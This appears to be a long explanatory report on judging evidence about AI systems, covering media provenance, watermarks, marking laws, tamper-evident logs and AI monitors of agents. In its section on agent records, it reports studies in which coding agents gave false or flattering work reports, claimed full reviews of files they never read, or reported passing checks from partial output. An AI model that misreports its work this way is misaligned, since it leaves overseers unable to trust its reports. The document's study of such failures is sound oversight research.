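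But suppose the official wrongly thinks that the auditor reports faults in 60 per cent of faulty systems and 40 per cent of sound ones. The same finding then raises the official's confidence to only 60 per cent. If the law allows the official to suspend a system only when a fault is at least 80 per cent likely, the official cannot suspend this one. Reaching that level would take four such findings from auditors who the official believed had worked independently.

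The trust surveys suggest that some members of the public might react like this official. Most people would hear about an audit from the news, which fewer than three in ten Americans say they trust. Given the political split in the Gallup figures, some groups would probably discount the story more than others, especially if the company or regulator already had political enemies. But none of the surveys described here included questions about AI auditors, and officials can read an audit report for themselves.

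Even a convincing source does not always end doubt. In January 2021 Donald Trump shared a video on Twitter in which he conceded the 2020 election, and Ternovski and colleagues report that some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake. They strongly wanted it to be false. People who depend on an AI product, or have campaigned against it, may be just as reluctant to accept an audit that goes against them.

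The problem could be worse in countries where people have little reason to trust any institution. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes real deepfakes, which make people believe something false, from genuine material that people mistake for deepfakes, which makes them more sceptical of the truth in general. It describes a setting with limited trust in institutions, tight control of information and heavy online propaganda. If an auditor published a sound finding there, there might be no court, newspaper or regulator that most people would trust to judge it.

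## Provenance schemes for media

People who trust neither a recording nor whoever supplied it can sometimes check its *provenance*, a technical record of its origin and any later changes. Photographs have carried notes about the camera and date for decades, but anyone with ordinary software can rewrite those notes without leaving a trace. Newer schemes add a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if someone alters the file or the record.

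The best-known scheme is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. An evaluator checking a credential has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed the file, which is often easier than judging by eye whether a picture is real.

### From the camera to the evaluator

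Suppose a press photographer sees a delivery robot knock someone over and takes a picture. The camera attaches a signed record in four steps:

1. It computes a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that depends on every part of it. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and a good method makes it impractical to construct another picture with the same one.
2. It writes statements about the picture. Nikon's cameras, for example, can record the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.
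3. It combines the statements and the hash into a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It binds everything together and stores it with the picture. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls this bundle a *manifest*.

The secret key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. An approved authority issues a *certificate* that links the public key to its owner.

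At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. This changes the hash, so the editing program writes a second manifest with the new hash, a list of the changes and a link to the first manifest, and signs it with its own key. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that manages such records for pictures from two of its cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

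A safety inspector later downloads the picture and opens it in a *validator*, a program that checks the record. Let $x$ be the picture the newspaper signed, $x'$ the one the inspector has, $h$ the hash calculation, $m$ the signed claim, $s$ the signature and $K$ the public key. The validator checks that

$$h(x') = h(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Verify}_K(m, s) = \text{true}$$

The first check fails if anyone has changed the picture since the newspaper signed it. The second fails if anyone has changed the claim or signed it with another key. The validator then checks whether the certificate for $K$ belongs to a signer on its *trust list* and was valid at the time of signing. A trusted timestamp lets it determine this validity even after the certificate has expired.

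If every check succeeds, the inspector knows which certificate was used to sign the file and that nobody has changed the file since. The signer may be a program rather than a person. A photographer who wants to vouch for the picture personally can add a second signature, which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats as evidence separate from the program's signature.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft stress that valid provenance data is "not proof that the content is true". For example, an authentic photo of a person lying in front of a robot may seem to show an accident when the person lay down there while the robot was standing still. A caption can also misdescribe an unaltered picture.

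### Watermarks and fingerprints

Credentials are easy to lose because they are stored alongside the picture, and a screenshot doesn't copy them. A *watermark* is part of the picture or sound itself. A program adds it by making many changes to the pixels or audio that are too small for people to notice, and a decoder later checks for the pattern. Robust watermarks survive some editing and compression, while fragile ones are designed to break so that changes can be detected. The watermark may contain details of the file's origin or only a number that points to a record elsewhere.

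Text has no pixels to adjust, so a common method works on the choice of words. At each step, a secret rule marks half the vocabulary as favoured, and the model leans towards those words. A detector that knows the rule counts how many of the $T$ words in a passage were favoured. If the count is $k$, the result is

$$z = \frac{k - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Ordinary writing has a $z$ near zero. If the model picks favoured words 70 per cent of the time, a 400-word answer has a $z$ of about 8, which practically never happens by chance. A 25-word answer has a $z$ of only about 2, and roughly one in 40 unmarked passages would score at least that high. Young and colleagues note that text watermarks perform worse on short passages and that paraphrasing weakens them.

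A *fingerprint* is a "soft" hash that a company computes from a simplified version of a picture and stores in a database, leaving the file unchanged. Unlike the hash in a credential, a soft hash stays the same after minor edits, so a resized copy still matches. Unrelated pictures can occasionally match too, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person look at each match.

One proposal uses three methods in order. A validator first looks for a valid credential. If there is none, it looks for a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, and compares the hash in that manifest with the file's hash. If this also fails, an investigator can try a fingerprint search.

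Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results for media made and signed in a secure data centre. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file and its record were unchanged. All 20 involved a matching hash, either from the attached credential or from a credential recovered through the watermark.

A watermark works well for recovering a credential that a website has removed, as long as the website leaves the picture alone. If the website also compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the evaluator has only a lower-confidence sign of where the picture came from.

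| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential | Which certificate signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer's statements are true |
| Watermark | The file probably passed through a tool that adds this mark | How much of it is synthetic, and any later edits |
| Fingerprint match | The file resembles one in the database | Whether the two are the same |
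| Nothing found | Very little, while most genuine files lack credentials | Where the file came from |

### Valid signatures on misleading files

An accurate record can mislead people if they see only part of it. Someone could use an AI tool to alter an unimportant corner of a genuine photograph and receive a correct record that AI changed the picture. A website that reduces this record to "made with AI" would cast doubt on the whole photograph. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and suggest showing viewers the original picture and the area that changed. A company that wants to dismiss a genuine recording could point to a "made with AI" label, which would support its claim much better than a bare denial.

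A provenance scheme can fail by putting a valid signature on a fake image. Nikon released software on 27 August 2025 that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, and it confirmed a fault on 4 September, according to an email in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could sign images fraudulently. Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking every certificate can undermine honest pictures too, because it includes the certificates used to sign them.

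Honest users lost their certificates too, because timestamps could not distinguish their pictures from fraudulent ones. The camera would have signed both while its certificate was valid. An inspector who checked a picture in the first week might have accepted a signature that could no longer be trusted a month later. Evaluators who rely on a credential for an important decision should therefore check it again before they act.

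The reliability of a provenance record depends partly on the security of the device that signs it. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera or recorder cannot give high confidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. Secure chips help. Recent phones protect the signing process better than most personal computers do, and data centres protect it better still. As a result, the record attached to an AI-generated picture from a large provider may be more reliable than the one attached to a genuine photograph.

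### When there is no credential

A missing credential counts against a recording only to the extent that a genuine one would have had it. Let $g$ be the evaluator's starting probability that an item is genuine, $a$ the share of genuine items that reach evaluators with a valid camera credential, and $b$ the share of fakes that do. Without a credential,

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{missing})=\frac{(1-a)\,g}{(1-a)\,g+(1-b)(1-g)}$$

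The table assumes that the evaluator starts at 90 per cent and that 1 per cent of fakes carry a fraudulent credential:

| Genuine items with a credential | Belief if a valid credential is present | Belief if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 31.3% |

At low adoption, a missing credential barely changes the evaluator's belief, and a valid one is only weak evidence that an item is genuine, because genuine items are only twice as likely as fakes to have one. At high adoption, a missing credential is much stronger evidence that an item is fake. These figures hold the share of fraudulent credentials constant, although forgers would have more reason to obtain credentials once people expected them.

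Even if 95 per cent of genuine items carried a credential, an organisation that rejected everything without one would lose genuine evidence. Out of 1,000 items, 900 of them genuine, it would discard 45 genuine items along with 99 of the 100 fakes.

The relevant adoption rate is the one for the particular kind of source. If people who leak recordings sign almost none of them, the top row of the table applies to a leaked recording, even if newspapers sign nearly all their pictures.

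A credential also helps only if it is still attached when the picture reaches the evaluator. If cameras signed 60 per cent of genuine pictures but a website kept the credential on only a tenth of those, 6 per cent of genuine pictures would reach the evaluator with one.

### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Tests suggest that platforms often don't preserve credentials. In a Washington Post experiment recorded in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials of an AI-generated video or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, but viewers had to click into the description to find the notice, which did not mention AI.

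Platforms can read a credential and display a label without passing the credential on, so labels have to be tested separately. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

A second audit in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

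Companies mark AI-generated images in different ways, which is part of the problem. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news media standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's image tool used an older kind of metadata, while OpenAI's and Google's used C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Getting platforms to read both formats would be much easier than building a reliable detector.

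An investigator can use these rates to estimate how likely an unlabelled picture is to be AI-generated. Suppose a fifth of the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and no genuine picture has a label. If the platform labels 67 per cent of AI pictures, about 8 per cent of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated. At Instagram's rate in the audit, the figure is about 18 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent among all pictures.

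The real figures could be worse, because Indicator used well-known commercial tools whose makers have promised to mark their output. Anyone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to lack these disclosures.

### How viewers interpret credentials

A credential can cause mistakes even when it reaches the viewer. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a mock social media feed. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same feed with icons that opened each item's history, and rated everything again.

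The histories helped most with composites, which were made from several pictures to deceive viewers. Agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.92 points for lifestyle posts and 0.82 points for posts on national topics.

About half the participants saw a feed in which some histories were marked "incomplete" or "invalid". The average changes in agreement were:

| History shown | True claims | False claims |
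|---|---|---|
| Normal, with no other kinds in the feed | no significant change | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Each row covers different posts, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But Feng and colleagues also compared people who saw the same post with different icons. For one genuine news article, an "incomplete" history lowered agreement with the true claim by 0.43 points more than a normal history did.

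Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Some suspicion of an invalid record is sensible, because tampering can invalidate it. But an innocent edit in a program that does not support the standard can also break the hash. The right response depends on how often each happens, which participants had no way of knowing.

Everyone in the experiment rated the plain feed first, so some of the changes may come from looking at the posts twice. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, which makes editing software that supports credentials, though bias in the company's favour is less of a concern because the results were unfavourable. Changing the icon's design or wording made no significant difference, so a better name for the feature is unlikely to fix the confusion.

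Every post in the second feed had a history, so the study cannot show what people infer when one is missing. It does show that marks on some posts can affect how people see others. Posts with a normal history gained slightly more trust (0.08 points) when other posts in the feed had incomplete or invalid histories. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more suspicious of media without provenance as credentials become common. By the calculation above, some of that suspicion would be justified once adoption is high enough, but people may become suspicious well before then.

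### Privacy and exclusion

A record of who made a picture, and when, can endanger the person who made it. An employee who secretly films a failed safety test would not want a credential that leads back to their phone. A witness who films police violence may be at even greater risk.

Supporters of the standard reply that the signer need not be a named individual, and that people can choose whether to add their identity. The certificates can still reveal something about the signer. Microsoft describes ways to hide more of this, from pseudonyms to stronger anonymity, and has released a prototype of the most private methods. Even if these work, they solve only part of the problem, because a court may accept that a genuine camera took a picture and still want to question the photographer.

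The other objection is that credentials favour people with new equipment and a good connection. Young and colleagues acknowledge that secure online signing is unavailable or undesirable in many high-risk situations. An outsider's recording often matters most in those situations. Young and colleagues recommend better security in ordinary devices, and several recent cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone already support the standard. These improvements will not help someone who has an old phone or who removes the credential for safety.

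Evaluators can best protect these people by not treating a missing credential as proof of forgery. This is fairer, and the adoption calculation suggests it is also more accurate. Other footage and testimony can serve as evidence in place of the credential.

### Marking laws in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest in requiring marks on AI output. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

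The European Union gave providers of systems on the market before August four more months to comply with the marking rule. That extension ended on 2 December (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026), so the rule now covers older systems as well as new ones.

The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in final form on 10 June, describes how to comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that no single technique meets all the Act's requirements for content that might spread online, so under the code, most content should carry at least two layers of marking: signed metadata with a timestamp, and a hidden watermark. Fingerprinting or logging is optional. According to IPTC, C2PA is the only technology that fits the description of the metadata layer, although the code does not name it. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a provider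 has complied with the Act.

Companies have also had to decide what to do about text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's writing.

Ball objects that an ordinary viewer learns nothing from a mark that only machines can read. The separate duty to label deepfakes partly addresses this, but it relies on the person who publishes the deepfake to label it. Public detectors would help others check, but few exist. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

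California's AI Transparency Act covers more of the chain. Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, while lawmakers were still working on amendments:

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | AI providers | Add hidden marks, offer visible ones and supply a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large platforms | Keep provenance data where feasible and show it to users |
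| January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they record |

The platform duty would address the losses the audits found. The last duty matters most for genuine evidence, because most marking laws concern only AI output. But Young and colleagues warn that parts of the law require more than the technology can do. Marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as feasible, but skilled attackers can remove even the best current watermarks. Young and colleagues also fear that platforms will end up displaying older metadata that anyone can edit. A false date in an official-looking panel might leave a user worse off than no date.

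China's rules on "deep synthesis" require providers to mark AI-generated or edited content, keep logs and put conspicuous labels on material that might mislead the public. They also forbid anyone from deleting or concealing the labels. Further measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

Narrower rules exist elsewhere. Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026) reports that the EU, India, China and New York now require AI labels on some advertisements. Early evidence suggests that compliance is poor. Rijo's *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (2026) describes a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it.

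The rules do not cover every advertisement, so that does not measure how many advertisers broke the law. Resemble AI may also have flagged some files wrongly. If it flagged 2 per cent of the genuine files, about a fifth of its flags would be mistakes. Neither problem could change the basic finding, because there were only two disclosures among more than 3,000 files.

### Uses for raters, approvers and investigators

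Raters benefit least from these schemes because most of what they check is text, and Content Credentials work with only a few kinds of text file, such as PDFs and Office documents. Watermarks could help with long passages that nobody has rewritten. A rater who learned that the same model had written three pages would know not to count them as three independent sources, though any of them could still be accurate. But the rater would need a detector for each company's watermark and time to use it.

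Provenance is also of limited use to someone approving an agent's work. A signature on a screenshot can show which program produced it and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the agent completed the task, and the agent may control what appears on the screen. A signed log of the agent's actions would be more useful to the approver than a signed screenshot.

Investigators, courts and reporters stand to gain the most, because they can ask for the original file instead of relying on a copy from social media. They can also use weaker evidence that would confuse the public. Young and colleagues recommend showing ordinary viewers only high-confidence results, while giving forensic investigators access to the rest. For example, a fingerprint match might lead an investigator to an earlier version of a video, even if it proves nothing by itself.

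A credential could also shorten disputes like the one over Elon Musk's recorded statements about Autopilot. If the conference organiser had signed the interview when it was published, Tesla could have checked the file within minutes and would have had much less reason to withhold an answer. The signature would have settled only whether the organiser released that recording. Someone could still have accused the organiser of faking it, but that accusation is more specific, and the organiser could answer it in court.

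Credentials are weaker when the signer is the company under investigation. Its signature on a recording of a safety test shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but the company may have staged the test or left out the failures. A timestamp from an independent service helps a little more, because the company cannot make a recording after an incident and claim it was made before. For this to work, a regulator would have to require signing at the time of the test rather than when the investigation begins.

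Developers could let users export signed transcripts of chatbot conversations. A regulator could then verify that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer without asking the developer whether a screenshot was genuine. Auditors could sign their reports in the same way, so that officials and journalists could tell a real report from an altered one. But an official who thinks the auditor is incompetent or biased would be no more inclined to act on a signed report.

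## Verifiable records of what AI agents did

People who approve an agent's work rely mostly on summaries, test results and logs that the agent or the software around it produced. They are like an auditor who has only the company's own account.

AI agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In four-fifths of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review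 or did not mention the unread files.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

### What "all tests passed" depends on

Tests seem to let developers check an agent's work without relying on the agent's own account of it. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treated tests as a guarantee of correct code.

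Suppose an agent fixes a rounding error in a payments program and reports that all tests passed. A *harness*, the software that runs tools on the model's behalf, started the test program. The test program printed its results and returned an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The harness passed the output to the model and saved a log, and the model wrote the sentence that the approver reads. To rely on that sentence, the approver needs answers to several questions, each from a different record. The examples are from Yang and colleagues, except the one about the final version, which is from *AgentSWE*:

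| Question | Record that would help | A case where the report was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the check pass? | Full output and exit code | An agent kept one line of a code checker's output and reported "All clean". A later check found an error. |
| Did the tests run on the final version? | Hashes of the tested and delivered code | An agent vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. |
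| Did they test realistic conditions? | The tests and their settings | A plugin passed a test with an imitation client, then hung in real use. |
| Did the change reach its destination? | The code repository's own history | After 225 tests passed, the agent sent the change to the wrong branch. |

In the last two cases the tests really had passed, so even a perfectly secure log of the test run would have confirmed the results without revealing the problem.

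### Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints

A signature protects a single log entry in the same way as it protects a photograph. To protect the sequence of entries as well, a system can link them in a *hash chain*. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry $i$ covers its content $e_i$, its number and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i)$$

If someone changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 40 of 100, the hash of entry 40 no longer matches. Whoever runs the log can hide the change by recalculating every hash from 40 to 100, so that the new chain verifies. Another party, such as an auditor, can detect this if it already holds the original $h_{100}$ as a *checkpoint*, because the rewritten chain will end in a different value.

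None of this helps when an entry was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness. They then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Designers of such systems know about this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

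An attack in May 2026 showed the limits of signatures. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an account from the software security framework SLSA, describes how attackers hijacked the automated process that builds a popular set of web development packages. They published 84 malicious packages with valid signed records that correctly named the source and the build process. The runs that published the packages had failed because a test step caught a problem, but checking only the signatures would not have revealed the failure.

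| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Which key signed an entry, and that the entry is unchanged | Whether the entry is true, what it means, and whether anyone authorised the action |
| Hash chain | That the entries and their order match the chain | Whether the operator rewrote the whole chain |
| Outside checkpoint | That earlier entries are unchanged since the checkpoint | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
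| Independent second record | What passed through a point the agent's software does not control | Actions that took another route, and whether anyone authorised them |

### A second record

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Records can have gaps even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model requests several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool requests that the model had made.

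Their remedy is a separate program that records the traffic between harness and model, the processes started and the files changed. Comparing this record with the harness's log reveals omissions, which appear only in the record, and invented or altered entries, which appear only in the log. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 planted changes. It found no invented or altered text in the 84 untouched logs, but it found real gaps in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent.

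Readers who had only the log did far worse. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals, a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of altered logs but also 42 per cent of the originals, so it was worse at telling them apart, with a $d'$ of about 1.2. Panels of three people had a $d'$ of about 0.95.

The source of the second record also matters. In another experiment, the researchers set up a harness to change failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them. The record of the model's traffic contained the same falsehood as the log. The exit code, recorded separately, exposed it in all 11 runs in which tests failed. For claims about tests, a record from the machine that ran them is therefore more reliable than a record of the conversation with the model. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method's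 accuracy on much longer work is unknown.

### Claims that records can settle

Even complete records cannot settle a vague claim. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that a claim must specify four things before anyone checks it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They apply this to six claims that companies commonly make:

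| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the documented one | Matching identifiers for the model, tools and controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls |
| Every external action is logged | A two-way match with an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every record |
| A person approves everything sent outside | A prior approval, held on a separate server, covering each action and its details | What the approver understood |
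| The agent follows a given policy | The policy version in force, checked against the action and approval records | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as not revealing identities |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a chain checked against an outside checkpoint, plus an independent record | Events no second record covers |
| An evaluation shows that the agent spots excessive permissions | The version tested, a repeatable run, and results by data source against a trivial baseline | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

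In Zhao and colleagues' invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. They narrow this to a claim an auditor can check: a person approved the recipient and attachment before the agent sent each external email with an attachment in March. For one email, the agent's log records a confirmation click in the agent's own chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the right verdict is "undecidable", not "violation". The mail gateway also shows four emails where the agent's signed log has three, although the log's signatures and chain still verify.

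A claim such as "a person approved every email the agent sent" is much harder to prove than to disprove. Suppose the agent's log shows two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log would be identical in both cases, so the log alone can't prove that a person approved every email, even if it is signed.

In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) suggests measuring coverage as the share of expected events that have a record. In the email example, coverage is 75 per cent if the expected number of emails comes from the gateway, but it would be 100 per cent if that number came from the agent's log.

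By this standard, "all tests passed" should become something like "the build server ran every test in version 3 of the suite on the delivered code, and none failed". The build server's record could confirm or refute that claim. Zhao and colleagues have not tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records are needed to check which claims.

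### Missing runs

A developer who evaluates an agent could leave out whole runs, not just single actions. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses this by having the developer sign a list of all planned runs before starting. Each run must end with a signed receipt. A verifier recalculates the reported results from the evidence and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive".

Zhu and Chang first applied the verifier to 1,392 records of simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers. It reproduced all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit, including one that an experiment was invalid because the groups it compared had used different offer formats. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that five matches are weak evidence of accuracy. The verifier also handled all 11 planted faults as expected and did not flag any of eight harmless changes.

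They then made 30 new runs from a signed list. Buyers accepted 24 offers and rejected six. A developer could have raised the reported acceptance rate from 80 to 100 per cent by hiding the six rejections, while still using only genuine receipts. With the list in place, withholding even one receipt changed the coverage verdict to "inconclusive". The list cannot reveal runs that a developer never put on it, such as private rehearsals.

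### Finding evidence in long records

A complete record is useful only if someone finds the relevant part. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight AI models as monitors on 300 software examples. In 100 of these, the researchers had made five changes to a program's behaviour that its existing tests did not catch. For example, a scoring program could accept answers with a similar meaning when its documentation requires an exact match, and still pass all its tests. Given the program and its documentation, the best models scored 0.51 out of 1 for locating the changes. A tool that groups evidence by behaviour, with links to the source, raised the best score to about 0.61.

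Another 100 examples came from real sessions, and monitors had to find a decision in each that warranted the user's attention. On average across three models, monitors found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest third of records and 42 per cent of the longest third. The grouping tool added about 11 percentage points for the longest records. The benchmark scored AI monitors and did not measure whether their findings help people make better decisions.

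### The altered dossiers

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controls only part of the network, so the system collects a dossier of observations from several routers before it declares a task complete.

The researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound dossiers. Each altered version had one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from a command outside the declared set, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw router output. Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each dossier three times and accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A narrow rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

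Running a verifier again or consulting the other one would not have helped, because each gave the same answer every time and the two agreed on every dossier. But the experiment was very small, with 24 altered dossiers from only six tasks on small networks, and both verifiers are now old. The checker got a perfect score, but the researchers had written its rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, and it would not recognise other kinds. The result supports using fixed rules for defects that people can define precisely in advance, such as a mismatch between the tested and delivered code.

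AI verifiers can do better when told what to look for. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra caught 87 per cent of unfaithful claims when given a list of common reporting errors, and 60 per cent when only asked to find such claims. But it was checking reports against session records, and could not have detected whether those records were false.

### Cost, confidentiality and keys

These records need little storage. ClaimReceipt added 9.9 kilobytes per transaction and 0.021 per cent to the time the model took. Dai and colleagues' second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, though a record 1.08 times the size of the logs would have been enough.

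Evaluators' attention is limited. Yang and colleagues recommend routine checks, with the most effort on claims that people rely on when deciding what to merge, deploy or build on. Software can help by comparing two records and sending people only the mismatches. SLSA also describes having a trusted verifier check the records once and publish a signed summary for everyone else. Users of the summary then depend on that verifier's competence and honesty.

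Detailed logs can also expose customers' data and trade secrets. In *aiAuthZ*, an operator can erase the sensitive contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover only digests of those contents. An auditor can still confirm that the agent received permission for an action, but can't examine the erased details. When Zhu and Chang withheld the private data, the verifier could still confirm that no run was missing, but all six economic claims became inconclusive. An auditor who wants to check results therefore needs confidential access to the data.

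The hardest objection is that an auditor may still have to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own systems does not remove this need. ClaimReceipt's prototype used separate keys for separate roles, but one operator held them all. Dai and colleagues partly addressed the problem by using the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, which matched their second record exactly. This works when the operator is a customer of the provider. If the company under investigation runs its own model, it holds both copies, so an auditor would need a record from someone else, such as an independent laboratory that ran the tests.

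## Inoculation and training for evaluators

Even with better records, evaluators will often have to judge evidence that has no signature or second source. Researchers have therefore tried to improve people's judgment as well as the evidence. The best-studied method is *inoculation*, or prebunking, which warns people about a kind of manipulation and shows them a weakened example before they encounter the real thing. Other methods have people practice the task and then tell them which answers were right.

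Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling false items from true ones or only more suspicious.

### McGuire's theory

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied how to make people harder to persuade. They chose widely held beliefs that people had rarely had to defend, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. Their method was modelled on vaccination. People first had to realise that a belief could be challenged, either from an explicit warning or from meeting an argument against it. They then read weak arguments against the belief, along with refutations. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, once people feel threatened enough to defend a belief, a stronger sense of threat does not necessarily make them more resistant.

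In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. The beliefs were that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. Some students read essays that raised and refuted arguments against the beliefs, some read only arguments in favour, and the rest read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs. On a 15-point scale, average belief fell by 1.4 points among students who had read the refutations, 2.4 among those who had read only supporting arguments, and 2.2 among those who had read nothing. For antibiotics alone, students who had read the refutations did not resist the attack significantly better than those who had read nothing.

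This kind of inoculation protects a belief whether or not it is true. It could work against a falsehood that an organisation already knows about. For example, a developer could show raters the preprints about the invented disease bixonimania and explain that their author does not exist. But inoculation would be a poor way to prepare an auditor, who has to stay open to evidence that a system is unsafe. An auditor who had already read and dismissed weak arguments that a system is unsafe might be slower to accept a strong one.

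### From claims to techniques

*Technique-Based Inoculation Against Real-World Misinformation* (2022) distinguishes inoculation against particular claims from inoculation against the techniques people use to mislead. Technique training can cover claims that nobody has anticipated, provided they rely on familiar methods. Fransen and colleagues point out that McGuire's version strengthens what people already believe about a topic, while technique training helps them recognise manipulative messages. People may still be influenced by a message they recognise as manipulative.

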